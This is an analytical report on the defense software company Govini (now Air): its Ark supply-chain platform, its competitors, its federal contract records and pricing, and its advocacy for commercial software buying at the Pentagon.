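# Govini's place in the defense technology and military AI industry

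## What Govini sells and how it differs from Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI

Govini is an American software company that sells mainly to the US military offices responsible for acquisition (developing, buying and fielding equipment) and sustainment (keeping fielded equipment working through parts, repair and supply). Staff there use its main product, Ark, to find out who makes a part, who owns the maker, what could replace the part and which supplies are likely to run short. The company, based in Arlington, Virginia, changed its name to Air in June 2026, but contract records and most writing about it still use the old name. The trade press counts it among the newer technology firms that sell to the Pentagon, the best known of which are Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, though its products have less in common with theirs than the grouping suggests.

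### From market research to defense software

According to Nextgov's *Govini founder arrested on child solicitation charges* (2025), Eric Gillespie founded Govini in 2011 as a data provider that helped government contractors track contract awards and upcoming purchases. Over time, it moved into software for the agencies that buy from those contractors. Both groups can use much the same records. With a list of who sold what to which office, a contractor can look for business and the office can identify its suppliers.

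The move took years. Nelson (2020), writing for the trade site GovConWire, still called Govini a government market research company when Tara Murphy Dougherty became chief executive in January 2020. She had led the company's federal growth for two years, and had earlier worked in business development at Palantir and as a chief of staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

The investment firm Bain Capital invested $150 million in Govini in October 2025, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Virginia Business' *Arlington defense tech firm reaches unicorn status* (2025). Govini then had about 300 employees, and all its recurring revenue came from federal customers. Murphy Dougherty told the magazine that the money would speed up work on Ark's AI features and that Govini was looking to buy other firms, partly for their datasets.

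In November 2025 the board removed Gillespie, who had been chairman, after his arrest on four felony counts for allegedly soliciting sexual contact with a minor, according to Breaking Defense's *Govini removes founder from board following arrest* (2025). Pittsburgh's Channel 11 reported that the Pentagon was looking into the arrest and his security clearances. The company said he had not had access to classified information. Court documents at the time showed no plea, and no outcome of the case or the Pentagon's review has been widely reported since.

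On June 16, 2026, Ark became part of a platform called Enterprise Readiness. Murphy Dougherty (2026) explained in *$700 Million a Day is Spent on Readiness* that the work had expanded beyond acquisition and supply chain analysis, and that customers now wanted help coordinating everything that keeps a force ready to fight. The announcement at first changed only the marketing. Existing customers kept the same screens and bought the software the same way.

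### From records to recommendations

Govini divides its platform into three layers, which it calls Activation, Orchestration and Execution. In plainer terms, the company collects records, matches them, links them, lets people search them, and turns the result into a recommendation or a task.

Govini collects data from commercial and government sources. Sacra's *Govini*, a profile by an investor-research site, lists federal contract histories, supplier hierarchies, patent filings, venture capital rounds and shipping manifests. AUSA's *Govini*, an exhibitor's page on the website of the Association of the United States Army, gives the company's own counts of more than 150 million patents, 18.4 million products and 17.9 million organizations. Customers can add their own records. NCMS's *Focus Area* describes a project in which Ark connects to a maintenance center's existing logistics databases,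 repair records and engineering files without replacing them.

Matching is difficult, as Govini's own records show. Many contract notices list the company under its legal name, Poplicus Incorporated, while a 2025 press release uses Govini and one from July 2026 uses Air. The contract database HigherGov also lists its government supplier code, 7DR83. Software has to link all of these to one company without including other firms with similar names. Parts are difficult to match for the same reason, since a manufacturer's catalog number and the military's nine-digit national item identification number (NIIN) may both refer to the same switch. Govini's product pages don't give a method or an error rate for matching. This omission matters because a wrong match attaches the wrong owner or stock to every answer that depends on it.

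The matched records then go into a knowledge graph, a database that stores things (companies, parts, programs) and the links between them (makes, owns, fits into). Govini now calls its graph the Readiness Graph, and used to call it the National Security Knowledge Graph. An ordinary table is enough to look up who won a contract, but a graph makes it easier to follow a chain of links from a missile to an assembly, a part, a maker and the maker's foreign shareholder, without knowing beforehand how long the chain will be.

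People search the graph through six applications, which cover supply chain, science and technology, production, sustainment, logistics and modernization. Each has guided workflows, which Sacra says replace work that staff did in spreadsheets, and a search box that accepts plain English. The applications can produce a list of substitute parts, a report on a vendor, a forecast of a shortage, or tasks for staff or the software to carry out. Govini calls Ace its agentic AI engine, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out a series of steps by itself. According to NCMS, Ace works across the connected records.

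AI is most clearly used in these last two steps, where its documented uses are plain-language search, drafting risk assessments from a prompt, forecasting demand and running Ace's workflows. In May 2025 Govini announced that it would add Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to handle agent workflows and reports and to improve its datasets. The company's current home page, Air's *Close the Readiness Gap*, mentions models built on its own data and names no outside supplier. Companies also commonly use machine learning for matching, but it is unclear from Govini's public material whether Govini does.

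In a notice from August 2025, which appears in MySetAside's *Datamining SAAS CONTRACT TO POPLICUS INCORPORATED* (2025), the Pentagon describes its purchase from Govini as access to a large collection of commercial data, with AI and machine learning applied to problems from foreign influence to nuclear modernization. An order placed at Hill Air Force Base, Utah, in April 2026 covers Ark, a "data analytics solution", and "associated expert analytical support", according to HigherGov's *W9128Z25DA002-FA823226FB152* (2026). So at least some customers pay for Govini's analysts as well as its software. Govini's staff also set up program-specific pages called Application Hubs, according to the company's *Imagine, Build, & Field Capabilities Faster*.

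The marketing goes much further. Air's *Readiness is a real-time condition that can be continuously achieved* offers "the data no one else has", calls the product AI-native and presents it as the only platform to cover the whole life of a weapon. Anyone can collect or buy data on patents, contract awards and shipping, so anything exclusive must come from the cleaning and joining, or from data that customers supply. The "AI-native" label fits poorly with the claim on the company's home page that it has curated its data for more than a decade. Whether Ark is the only platform of its kind depends on how narrowly the category is defined. Murphy Dougherty's figure of $140 billion in defense programs managed on the platform measures the size of the programs, not how much their managers rely on the software.

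Govini's Ark has FedRAMP High authorization, the strictest level in the federal program for approving cloud services. It also has a provisional approval at Impact Level 5 from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which allows military offices to load sensitive unclassified data. Without the Impact Level 5 approval, a customer could search Govini's commercial records but could not safely combine them with its own maintenance history, and much of Ark's usefulness comes from combining the two.

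Software that maps suppliers can't show a foreign tie that nobody has reported, so a supplier with an unreported tie looks the same as one with none. GAO, the audit office of Congress, said in a July 2025 report on the Pentagon's knowledge of its foreign suppliers that more than 200,000 suppliers contribute to US weapons and other military goods. Officials disagreed on how to learn more about them. Some told GAO that the information was readily available, while others said that collecting it could cost too much or that suppliers might refuse to provide it.

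### Tracing a missile part

Minuteman III, the only land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in US service, shows why an office would pay for such a map. The missiles have been on alert since the 1970s. Bloomberg Government's *Aging US ICBM Could Be Extended Until 2050, Air Force Tells GAO* (2025) reported that Air Force officials told auditors they could keep the missiles until 2050, 11 years longer than planned, if the replacement, Sentinel, is delayed further, though problems with parts would grow. In May 2026 the Air Force asked industry how to keep the guidance system running that long, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026).

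Govini has worked on the missile since 2022. Some of that work was through BAE Systems, the prime contractor for ICBM integration support. A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires subcontractors, while "the primes" usually means the five largest US defense firms. In September 2025, Govini (2025) announced a fourth year of the BAE partnership. In July 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) awarded Govini a contract. *Air Wins DOW Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight* (Bennet, 2026) put its value at $31 million and said the work would continue at the ICBM program offices at Hill until June 2029. The contract covers obsolete parts for Minuteman III and help with purchasing for Sentinel.

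A headline sum of this kind can refer to a contract's ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under it, with no promise to do so, or to an obligation, which is money it has legally committed to pay. HigherGov lists the April order at Hill as worth "up to" $3 million, which is a ceiling. Bennet's report, which follows the company's announcement, does not divide the $31 million into ceilings and obligations.

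Suppose that an equipment specialist at Hill is running out of a switch. A commander of US Strategic Command described a real shortage of this kind to the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying the force was down to two of one type of switch for the Minuteman launch control centers, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Strategic Command "Down to Two of a Particular Type of Switch"*. The search below uses functions that Govini documents, but the firms, dates and quantities are illustrative.

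The specialist enters the switch's NIIN. Ark shows the stock on hand and, if the office has loaded its own maintenance records, estimates that the last spare will be used in fourteen months. Ark links the part to its maker, an Ohio firm that closed the production line in 1996 and sold the drawings to a second company, which is still in business and might restart production. Further links lead to the second company's parent and to a foreign investor who holds a third of the parent's shares. Ark has a tool for tracing such hierarchies to look for what the Pentagon calls foreign ownership, control or influence, and it can flag the shareholding for the specialist. Security staff decide whether the shareholding rules the company out.

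The specialist therefore looks for a substitute on one of Ark's screens, which lists interchangeable and substitutable NIINs. It shows a switch from a retired aircraft, with sixty in a Defense Logistics Agency warehouse, and a domestic firm that makes something similar. An agent such as Ace might draft the vendor report and the request to the engineers. The engineers then have to establish that the switch fits, survives the same conditions and satisfies the certification rules for nuclear weapon systems. A part may be listed as interchangeable because of an engineering decision about a different machine, and a resemblance between two catalog entries is even weaker evidence.

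According to Air's *Supply Chain and Sustainment*, the program office for the E-3, an Air Force radar plane, already uses Govini's software for a similar search. The office used to go through several data systems to find parts for grounded aircraft. The company reports that the software saves a lot of time and quotes the program office in support.

### Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and the direct rivals

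The firms that people compare with Govini sell quite different things, mostly to different parts of the military.

| Firm | What it sells | Main military users |
|---|---|---|
| Govini | Data on suppliers, owners and parts, with software to search and act on it | Program offices, maintenance depots, logistics staff |
| Palantir | General data platforms (Foundry, AIP) and the Maven system | Headquarters staff, intelligence analysts, commanders |
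| Anduril | Drones, other weapons, sensors and Lattice software | Combat units and command posts |
| Scale AI | Training data, model testing and AI agents | AI offices and planning staffs |
| Exiger, Interos, Sayari | Supplier screening and supply chain maps | Procurement and security staff |

Palantir's Foundry is a general tool that joins a customer's own data and lets the customer build applications with it. AIP adds AI models to the same base. The Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff identify and select targets. Govini's software comes with much of the data already collected, and with applications for a narrower set of jobs. An office could use Foundry to find out who owns a subcontractor four levels down its supply chain only if somebody had loaded the ownership records.

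Sacra nonetheless calls Palantir Govini's most direct competitor, mostly because the Army can easily buy Palantir's software. Palantir has a ten-year Army agreement with a ceiling of $10 billion that merges several earlier contracts. An Army office with easy access to Palantir's software may prefer to build a parts-tracking application there rather than buy another product. Govini's software is also easier to buy because the company has a blanket purchase agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies. Such agreements set terms in advance, often with several competing vendors, and agencies then place orders under them.

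Govini and Palantir compete to supply the application a logistics officer uses to plan a repair and the agents that do the paperwork. Their products can also complement each other. Govini's supplier records could feed a system built on Foundry, and an office can hold its operational data in one product while it looks up vendors in the other. This arrangement suits Palantir better than Govini if buyers come to regard the application as the product and the supplier data as an input to it. Enterprise Readiness, with its agents and its "Execution" layer, looks like an attempt to avoid that position, and it competes with Palantir more directly than Govini's old market research did.

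Anduril competes with Govini less directly. It makes weapons and sensors, and its Lattice software connects them so that a small crew can direct many machines. Sacra says the two companies compete for attention and budget, as almost any two Pentagon suppliers do. Both supply software for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army program to put battlefield data, communications and planning software on one system. Anduril has an NGC2 contract worth about $100 million, and Govini supplies logistics software. Anduril's product depends on the logistics that Govini's covers, since a plan to move a unit has to include its fuel and ammunition.

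Scale AI began by labeling data for companies that train AI models, and its military work has moved toward testing and using models. In February 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI office chose it to develop ways of testing large language models for military use. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, chose it to lead Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into operational planning at the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Scale AI and Govini both sell agents now, but Thunderforge's agents help staff plan a campaign, while Govini's look for parts and check vendors. Scale AI also has no catalog of military suppliers comparable to Govini's.

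Govini's closest rivals are less famous. Exiger screens suppliers for risks such as sanctions and foreign ownership. Interos sells a map of global supply chains built on a knowledge graph, as Govini's is, so that technique alone doesn't distinguish either company. Sayari says in *Defense Supply Chains and Foreign Adversaries* that it gathers trade data from more than 78 sources, traces who ultimately owns a company and flags links to sanctioned owners. Any of the three could plausibly have helped identify the foreign shareholder in the search for the switch. Govini has a stronger case at the start and end of that search, where the specialist needs military part numbers, warehouse stock and the program's own repair records as well as ownership data. That advantage matters much less to an office that only has to vet a new vendor.

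## What federal contract records show about its size

Govini shares the $919 million ceiling of a federal blanket purchase agreement with eight other companies. Reports about Govini often describe the agreement as a $919 million contract, and Virginia Business called it the company's largest. The General Services Administration (GSA) awarded the agreement, called SCRIPTS (Supply Chain Risk Illumination Professional Tools and Services), to the nine companies in March 2025. The ceiling covers a five-year term and a five-year option, and an agency can place its order with any of the nine.

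Twenty-three companies bid for the GSA's $919 million agreement for supply chain monitoring software, and nine won, according to Washington Technology's *GSA chooses 9 for $919M supply chain monitoring software pact*. The winners include IBM, Deloitte and Govini, which is listed under its legal name, Poplicus. Exiger is also listed, as Convergent Solutions, a company it bought in 2019. Interos sells through another winner, Carahsoft. At least two of Govini's direct rivals therefore have access to the same $919 million.

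Govini's publicity encouraged the misreading. In April 2025 the company corrected a press release about the agreement, changing "selected" in the headline to "awarded" a $919 million contract vehicle, and the text mentioned none of the other eight winners (Govini, 2025). Defense One's *Defense tech has a new unicorn* (2025) more accurately described Govini's share as "a slice" of SCRIPTS. Asplund's Sacra analysis, *$100M/year Palantir for supply chain*, argued that the agreement makes Govini the government's default supplier because agencies can now buy Ark in weeks. But agencies can buy from the other eight winners just as quickly.

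Govini's part of SCRIPTS is small so far. HigherGov's *47QTCA23D0063-47QTCA25A000A* lists a ceiling of $100 million for it, with about $2.4 million obligated by mid-2026. Two Navy orders from June and July 2026 would bring the total to at most $7.6 million, less than 1% of the headline figure.

### Money committed so far

Obligations are a better guide to the company's size. Sweetspot's *POPLICUS INCORPORATED*, a directory page based on federal award data, showed $312.1 million obligated across 147 awards as of May 2026. The Navy accounted for $148.5 million, nearly half of the total, followed by the Air Force with $51.2 million and the Army with $48.7 million.

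Most of the $312 million appears to come from one contract, which Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's in-house buying office, awarded in December 2019. HigherGov's *HQ003420D0002* says that agencies have obligated $256.1 million through it, but the page's summary panel lists $256.1 million as the value of current orders and $250.9 million as the amount obligated. The lower figure is probably right, since the panel lists the difference as money still to come. A directory of all Govini's awards should already include these orders, so adding the contract to the $312 million would count the same money twice.

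The contract's ceiling rose from $400 million to $514 million, according to HigherGov. In May 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would raise the ceiling again. SAM Daily's copy of the announcement, *Notice of Intent to Increase Ceiling* (2025), lacks the figures. GovSignals' *Notice of Intent to Increase Ceiling* summarizes it as an increase from $490 million to $520 million, needed because the contract had reached its ceiling early. The $490 million doesn't match HigherGov's $514 million, and neither site explains the difference. HigherGov values the existing orders at $468.6 million if agencies take up every option, nearly twice what they had obligated, so reaching the ceiling doesn't mean that agencies had spent $490 million.

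Two more contracts followed in August 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Aug. 15, 2025* (2025) announced a five-year, $49 million Army contract for Ark licenses, with funding to come from each order. Three days later, Washington Headquarters Services awarded a second contract, worth $49.95 million, according to SAM Daily's copy of the official notice. Govini (2025) called this one a "bridge contract", which keeps a service running until a longer contract replaces it.

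Agencies used the bridge contract quickly. Federal Compass' *DATAMINING SOFTWARE AS A SERVICE* lists 15 orders worth $28.2 million between August 21 and September 28, 2025, just before the federal budget year ended. Orders under the Army contract came more slowly. HigherGov's *W9128Z25DA002-N0003026F1000* records a $1.65 million order from the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs in January 2026, and its *W9128Z25DA002-HQ003426FE156* records a $6 million order from the Pentagon's acquisition office in April. With the $3 million order at Hill Air Force Base, orders under the Army contract total at least $10.65 million.

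| Contract | Ceiling | Obligated | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, December 2019 | $514 million (HigherGov) | $251–256 million | 4 |
| SCRIPTS, March 2025 (Govini's part) | $100 million | $2.4 million by mid-2026 | 23, with nine winners |
| Army, August 2025 | $49 million | At least $10.65 million by April 2026 | 1 |
| Pentagon bridge, August 2025 | $49.95 million | $28.2 million by September 2025 | 1 |

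Official notices confirm the size of the two August 2025 awards. The amounts obligated come from commercial sites that repackage federal data, and they could be off by several million dollars.

### The price of a seat

Govini doesn't publish a price on its product pages, but some award notices give both a total and a number of licenses. According to one notice, which Defense Daily reproduced, the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs paid $12.15 million for 81 licenses, or $150,000 each. HigherGov lists the notice under December 2024, but the work was due to finish on December 6, 2024, so the Navy may have bought the licenses a year earlier.

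The two Navy orders from 2026 each come to about $158,690 per license, almost 6% above the earlier price. Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, paid $2,062,972 for 13 licenses in June, according to HigherGov's *47QTCA25A000A-47QTCF26F0016*. In July it paid $3,173,804 for 20 more licenses for a submarine office, an order also listed in OrangeSlices AI's *Air secures US Navy NAVSEA Supply Chain Risk Management (SCRM) Subscription Licenses*. The product code in both orders includes "1YR-1U", which presumably means one year for one user.

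The bridge contract also seems to be based on the $150,000 price. Its $49.95 million ceiling is exactly 333 times that price, and the $28.2 million in orders would pay for 188 seats.

These prices imply a small number of users. Govini says it has $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Asplund gives a range of $15,000 to $150,000 per seat, so Govini probably has between about 670 and 6,700 seats, though one analyst with a license can produce reports for a whole office. Some of the money also pays for Govini's own analysts, as in the order at Hill, so dividing a total by the number of seats can overstate the price of the software.

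### Why so few companies bid

The Army advertised Govini's $49 million contract online and received one bid, which isn't unusual. Two much larger Army contracts announced the same day, $635 million for an ammunition plant and $399 million for a port in Alaska, also drew one bid each. A contract for grounds maintenance at an Air Force base in Virginia drew five bids.

Both Navy orders in 2026 also received one bid each, although the records classify them as full and open competition. The order descriptions contain Govini's own product code. If the Navy's requests to vendors also contained it, rivals had little reason to bid, and the single bids don't show how their products would have compared.

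The bridge contract also had only one offer. Agencies that limit competition generally have to publish a justification, and Washington Headquarters Services posted one on August 22, 2025, four days after the award. The listing in GovContractFinder's *Datamining SAAS Contract to Poplicus Incorporated* (2025) describes the purchase only as "Datamining SaaS Licenses" and doesn't include the reasoning. HigherGov's records of two of the contract's orders, *HQ003425DE006-HQ003425FE380* ($5.55 million, for the Defense Logistics Agency) and *HQ003425DE006-HQ003425FE410* ($9.6 million, for the Army), list "Urgency" as the reason for not holding a competition. Offices that already relied on Ark would have lost access if their licenses had run out, so the urgency may have been real. If so, the Pentagon was partly responsible for it, since officials knew by May that the old contract was nearing its spending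 limit.

One explanation for this is that Ark has no close substitute, since few rivals combine ownership data with military parts and repair records. The other is that buyers have become dependent on Govini. Once an office has loaded its records into Ark and trained its staff, switching is worthwhile only if a rival is much better or much cheaper. Govini called Ark "essential infrastructure" when it announced the bridge contract, a description consistent with both explanations.

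Earlier competitions give some support to the second. The Pentagon received four bids in 2019, when it asked in general terms for a data-mining platform. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology received nine offers for access to a web portal for collecting data on the semiconductor industry and chose Govini, according to Federal Compass' *LICENSES TO ACCESS A WEB PORTAL TO COLLECT SEMICONDUCTOR INDUSTRY DATA*. Both competitions were open only to small businesses, which kept out Palantir and other large firms. Other companies bid when agencies described a task, and the single bids came when agencies asked for Ark or licenses to it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the losing products may have been poor and Ark has changed a good deal since 2019. An open competition to replace the bridge contract, with requirements that don't name a product, would be a better test.

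Govini's rivals have also won federal work without competition. In September 2025 GSA ordered Interos licenses for the Navy through SCRIPTS without competition, according to GovContractFinder's *Department of Navy* (2025). Palantir received a follow-on contract, also without competition, to keep running the Army's Vantage data platform. Its potential value was $400.7 million, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Secures $401M Follow-On Army Vantage Support Contract*. That is somewhat less than the potential value of the orders under Govini's 2019 contract, so in this part of the market Govini has won work on a similar scale to Palantir's.

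### Size beside Palantir and Anduril

Govini's overall business is far smaller than Palantir's or Anduril's. Palantir's July 2025 agreement with the Army merged 75 contracts, according to Sacra's *Palantir Contract Threatens Govini*. Anduril's March 2026 agreement replaced more than 120 separate purchasing actions. The U.S. Army (2026) described the $20 billion ceiling on Anduril's agreement as the "maximum potential value, not an obligated amount", and the same caution applies to Palantir's $10 billion ceiling. Each ceiling applies to one company, so the fair comparison is with Govini's own Army contract, not SCRIPTS.

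| Firm | Revenue | Valuation | Army ceiling | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govini | $100 million (recurring, October 2025) | $1.25 billion | $49 million over 5 years | $9.8 million |
| Anduril | $1 billion (2024) | $30.5 billion | $20 billion over 10 years | $2 billion |
| Palantir | $3.44 billion (latest 12 months) | $426 billion | $10 billion over 10 years | $1 billion |

The revenue and valuation figures for Anduril and Palantir come from Asplund's October 2025 comparison and are now more than a year old. In it, Anduril had ten times Govini's revenue and Palantir had 34 times. The gap in Army contract ceilings is much larger. Per year, Anduril's ceiling is roughly 200 times Govini's and Palantir's is roughly 100 times, though Anduril's also covers hardware. Scale AI is hard to compare this way because much of its Pentagon work is developing and testing AI tools, while the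 Army contracts in the table are mainly for buying finished products.

Investors also valued Govini at only about 12 times its recurring revenue, compared with roughly 30 times revenue for Anduril and 124 times for Palantir. They may have doubted that a company with a specialized product and one main customer could grow as much as the other two.

Govini's $100 million figure is the annual rate at which subscriptions were bringing in money in October 2025. Bain Capital, the firm's new investor, announced it in *Defense Tech Unicorn Govini Surpasses $100 Million ARR Milestone* (2025). Defense One reported it as revenue for fiscal 2025, which is probably a mistake. Asplund estimates that recurring revenue was only $58 million at the end of 2024, so subscriptions are unlikely to have brought in $100 million over the year.

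Public records account for only part of that sum. Sweetspot's page shows $52.9 million obligated on the 32 awards still active in May 2026. Most of the license orders run for about a year, so the total should be fairly close to a year of direct sales to agencies. Subcontracts, such as Govini's missile work for BAE Systems, would fill some of the gap, as would classified contracts, which don't appear in public databases. The Pentagon also holds back award data for up to 90 days, according to OrangeSlices AI, and a company may count subscriptions that an agency has agreed to but not yet funded. How much each contributes is unknown.

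Contract records also can't show how often anyone uses the software or whether its answers are right. Renewals are a little more informative but easy to misread. Strategic Systems Programs bought 81 seats in the earlier order, while its $1.65 million order of January 2026 would pay for 11 at the old price. The office may have cut back or bought the rest through another contract. Naval Sea Systems Command's purchases look steadier. HigherGov's *HQ003420D0002-HQ003425FE134* puts its June 2025 spending at $2.1 million, enough for 14 seats, and the command bought 13 a year later. Staff there may have found Ark worth keeping, or the command may have had no replacement ready.

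## Its part in the campaign for commercial software at the Pentagon

Govini benefits when military offices buy existing software instead of paying a contractor to write it, and it has campaigned for them to do so, as have Palantir, Anduril and their investors. Palantir has made the case in court and before Congress, while Govini has relied mostly on articles, interviews, a yearly conference and its own reports on the defense industry's weaknesses.

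### The case for buying existing products

*Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025), by Palantir's chief technology officer, sets out the argument for commercial software at length. The Pentagon is the only customer for most military equipment, and it writes detailed requirements and plans its budgets years ahead. Companies that can sell elsewhere therefore leave, and the rest come to resemble the Pentagon. Many of their contracts are cost-plus, meaning the government reimburses costs and adds a fee, so contractors have little reason to finish sooner or spend less. A company selling a finished product has already paid to develop it, and the buyer can try it before committing much money. Sankar's favorite example is SpaceX, which he says developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion.

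Procurement rules also help the primes, which can afford specialists in government accounting and can wait two years for a budget decision. A startup may run out of money between a successful prototype and its first large order, a gap the industry calls the Valley of Death.

SpaceX is a favorable example because private companies also buy rocket launches. Missile submarines have few private buyers, and Sankar concedes that cost-plus contracts may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier. He also says specialist defense companies now receive 86% of defense spending, up from 6% before the Berlin Wall fell. The note under his chart limits the comparison to major weapon systems, which leaves out most office software.

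Govini fits Sankar's argument awkwardly. He wants the primes to have commercial businesses, partly to prove that they can compete, but in 2025 all of Govini's recurring revenue came from federal customers. Its software is commercial in that many offices license the same existing product, but ordinary businesses have not tested it. Govini also works for a prime, BAE Systems, on Minuteman III, so it has less reason than Palantir to attack the large contractors.

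### From the 1994 law to the 2025 rules

Since 1994, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act has required agencies to buy commercially available goods and services "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Charts New Terrain in Commercial Item Contracting* (2018). But the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in 2018 that agencies kept commissioning things already on the market, and that the paperwork on commercial purchases had multiplied since the act passed.

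Palantir showed that a vendor could enforce the preference in court. In December 2015 the Army asked for bids from companies that would develop the next version of its main intelligence-processing system. Palantir, which already sold a product of this kind, protested that the Army had ignored the 1994 law. GAO, which rules on bid protests as well as auditing agencies, rejected the protest. Palantir then sued and won, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. According to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Army had failed to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs before it asked for bids. The ruling blocked the purchase until the Army followed the law, but didn't require the Army to buy from Palantir. It also gave other software companies a precedent to cite.

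Congress had meanwhile opened another route through other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts, often for prototypes, exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The defense authorization act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production under such an agreement without a new competition. The number of these agreements grew from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

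In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this route the usual one for new software. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), he complained that the Pentagon still bought software as if it were hardware. According to a law firm's summary, *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* (2025), offices developing software now use a separate software process as their preferred method, and within it they use other transaction agreements and "commercial solutions openings" by default. In such an opening, an office describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the office can choose on merit without first writing detailed specifications.

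Two executive orders followed in April 2025. One gave commercial products first preference in defense purchasing. The other required contracting officers across the government to get approval before buying a custom-made product when a commercial one might do. Hegseth later abolished the Pentagon's central process for approving requirements, which critics blamed for years of delay. Congress's defense authorization act for 2026 gave senior buyers whole portfolios of related programs so that they could more easily shift money between programs and adjust schedules. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

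Some of that risk falls on taxpayers. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, encouraged other transaction agreements in some cases but told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that officials didn't know how many agreements they had signed or what they were worth, and GAO found similar problems in 2025. The agreements don't appear in the public database most people use to look up federal contracts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* also reported warnings that the software process could cause problems.

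The preference for commercial products probably helps Govini more than the wider use of other transaction agreements does. Its largest known contracts are ordinary ones, and several drew only one bid. Buying an existing product can save development time, but if an office decides on the product before asking for bids, competition does little to keep the price down.

### Murphy Dougherty's articles and the yearly summit

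Murphy Dougherty has made this case publicly for years. In a 2022 interview with Federal News Network, she called the procurement system "a nightmare" and said that any extra flexibility would help innovation. In an article for Breaking Defense, she urged the Pentagon to apply the idea behind smart home devices to munitions supply chains. Billy Fabian, then a Govini vice president, and Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued in the same publication that information now matters more in war than explosive weapons.

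She was more specific at a defense forum in December 2025, where she shared a stage with the secretary of the Navy and the Air force chief of staff. She objected to the label "defense business systems" for software that handles supply, maintenance and finance, according to the Reagan Foundation's transcript, *Harnessing Innovation to Enable Lethality*. She wanted the Pentagon to treat these systems as "warfighting enablers" and to prioritize and fund them accordingly. By her estimate, sustainment accounts for 70 to 80% of a weapon's lifetime cost, so she has a reasonable case for spending more effort on it. Reclassifying the software would also move Govini's products into a category with a larger budget.

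The company's main public event is its Defense Software and Data Summit. At the third, in February 2025, Murphy Dougherty said the country was "well past the point of desperately needing this change", according to Govini's *Resilient Capabilities, Enduring Strength* (2025). Speakers at the fourth, in Washington on March 10, 2026, included the under secretary of the Army, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, the deputy commander of US Strategic Command and the chief executive of RTX, one of the five largest prime contractors. Air's *The 2026 Defense Software & Data Summit Recap* (2026) praised the administration's acquisition policy and said the company was proud to help carry it out.

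Govini invited the guests to its summit, charged them nothing and demonstrated Ark throughout the day. Govini's *2026 Defense Software & Data Summit* describes the event as a "widely attended gathering", a term from federal ethics rules. Officials may accept free entry to such an event if their agency decides that their attendance serves the agency's interests. So the summit was legally an ordinary industry conference, but it was also a sales event where senior officials from several of Govini's customers spoke.

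### How the scorecards count

Govini's most quoted contribution is its National Security Scorecard, a yearly report it produces with Ark. For the 2022 edition, analysts regrouped the Pentagon's list of 14 critical technologies into 11 areas with many subdivisions, then assigned five years of federal spending to them. They counted contracts, grants, small-business research awards and other transaction agreements from the whole government, not only the Pentagon.

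Breaking Defense's *The US isn't investing nearly enough in critical tech to outpace China* reported that spending on critical technologies rose from $60.7 billion in fiscal 2017 to $117.2 billion in fiscal 2021. But most of the increase was for COVID-19. In 2021 civilian agencies spent nearly $40 billion on biotechnology and the Army more than $20 billion, together about half of that year's total if the figures don't overlap. Fabian told Federal News Network that spending on everything else had grown steadily but had not doubled. Murphy Dougherty agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that it had grown only about as fast as the federal budget.

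Govini nonetheless headlined its press release with "anemic spending increases" and said that US spending was low compared with China's. The first claim is defensible if pandemic money is excluded. The spending count covers only the United States, so it cannot by itself support the comparison with China.

Spending is also a poor measure of progress, because savings from commercial buying can look like neglect in the scorecard. Federal spending on space was flat over the five years, and spending on launch vehicles fell by 8.5%. Murphy Dougherty called space the best example of the gap between rhetoric and money, but she also thought cheaper commercial launches probably explained part of the fall.

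Another figure from the report has a similar weakness. Fabian said that only 4% of the government's suppliers in these technologies had venture capital or private equity backing, and took this as a sign that the Pentagon was failing to reach innovative firms. The interviewer replied that those suppliers might be the only venture-backed companies with anything useful to sell. We can't tell who was right without knowing how many suitable companies there were.

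Govini has changed the categories since then, which makes trends hard to follow across editions. *The 2023 National Security Scorecard* covered 12 technologies, and the *2024 National Security Scorecard* covered 15. The 2025 edition, still the latest listed on Air's *Insights* page in June 2026, switched to nine military missions, such as missile defense and nuclear deterrence. It also moved the emphasis from spending to suppliers and parts, which is closer to what customers use Ark for.

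Chinese firms made up between 7.8% and 11.1% of direct subcontractors in each of the nine missions, according to Breaking Defense's *Nearly one in 10 'Tier 1' subcontractors to defense primes are Chinese* (2025). The reporters calculated the overall share of 9.3% themselves by adding up the missions, which could count a company several times. These are shares of companies, not of money or essential parts, so a packaging maker could count as much as a maker of guidance chips. The scorecard doesn't attempt to identify which parts are critical. Murphy Dougherty said that was the harder task, and that removing China from the supply chain entirely might not be the right goal.

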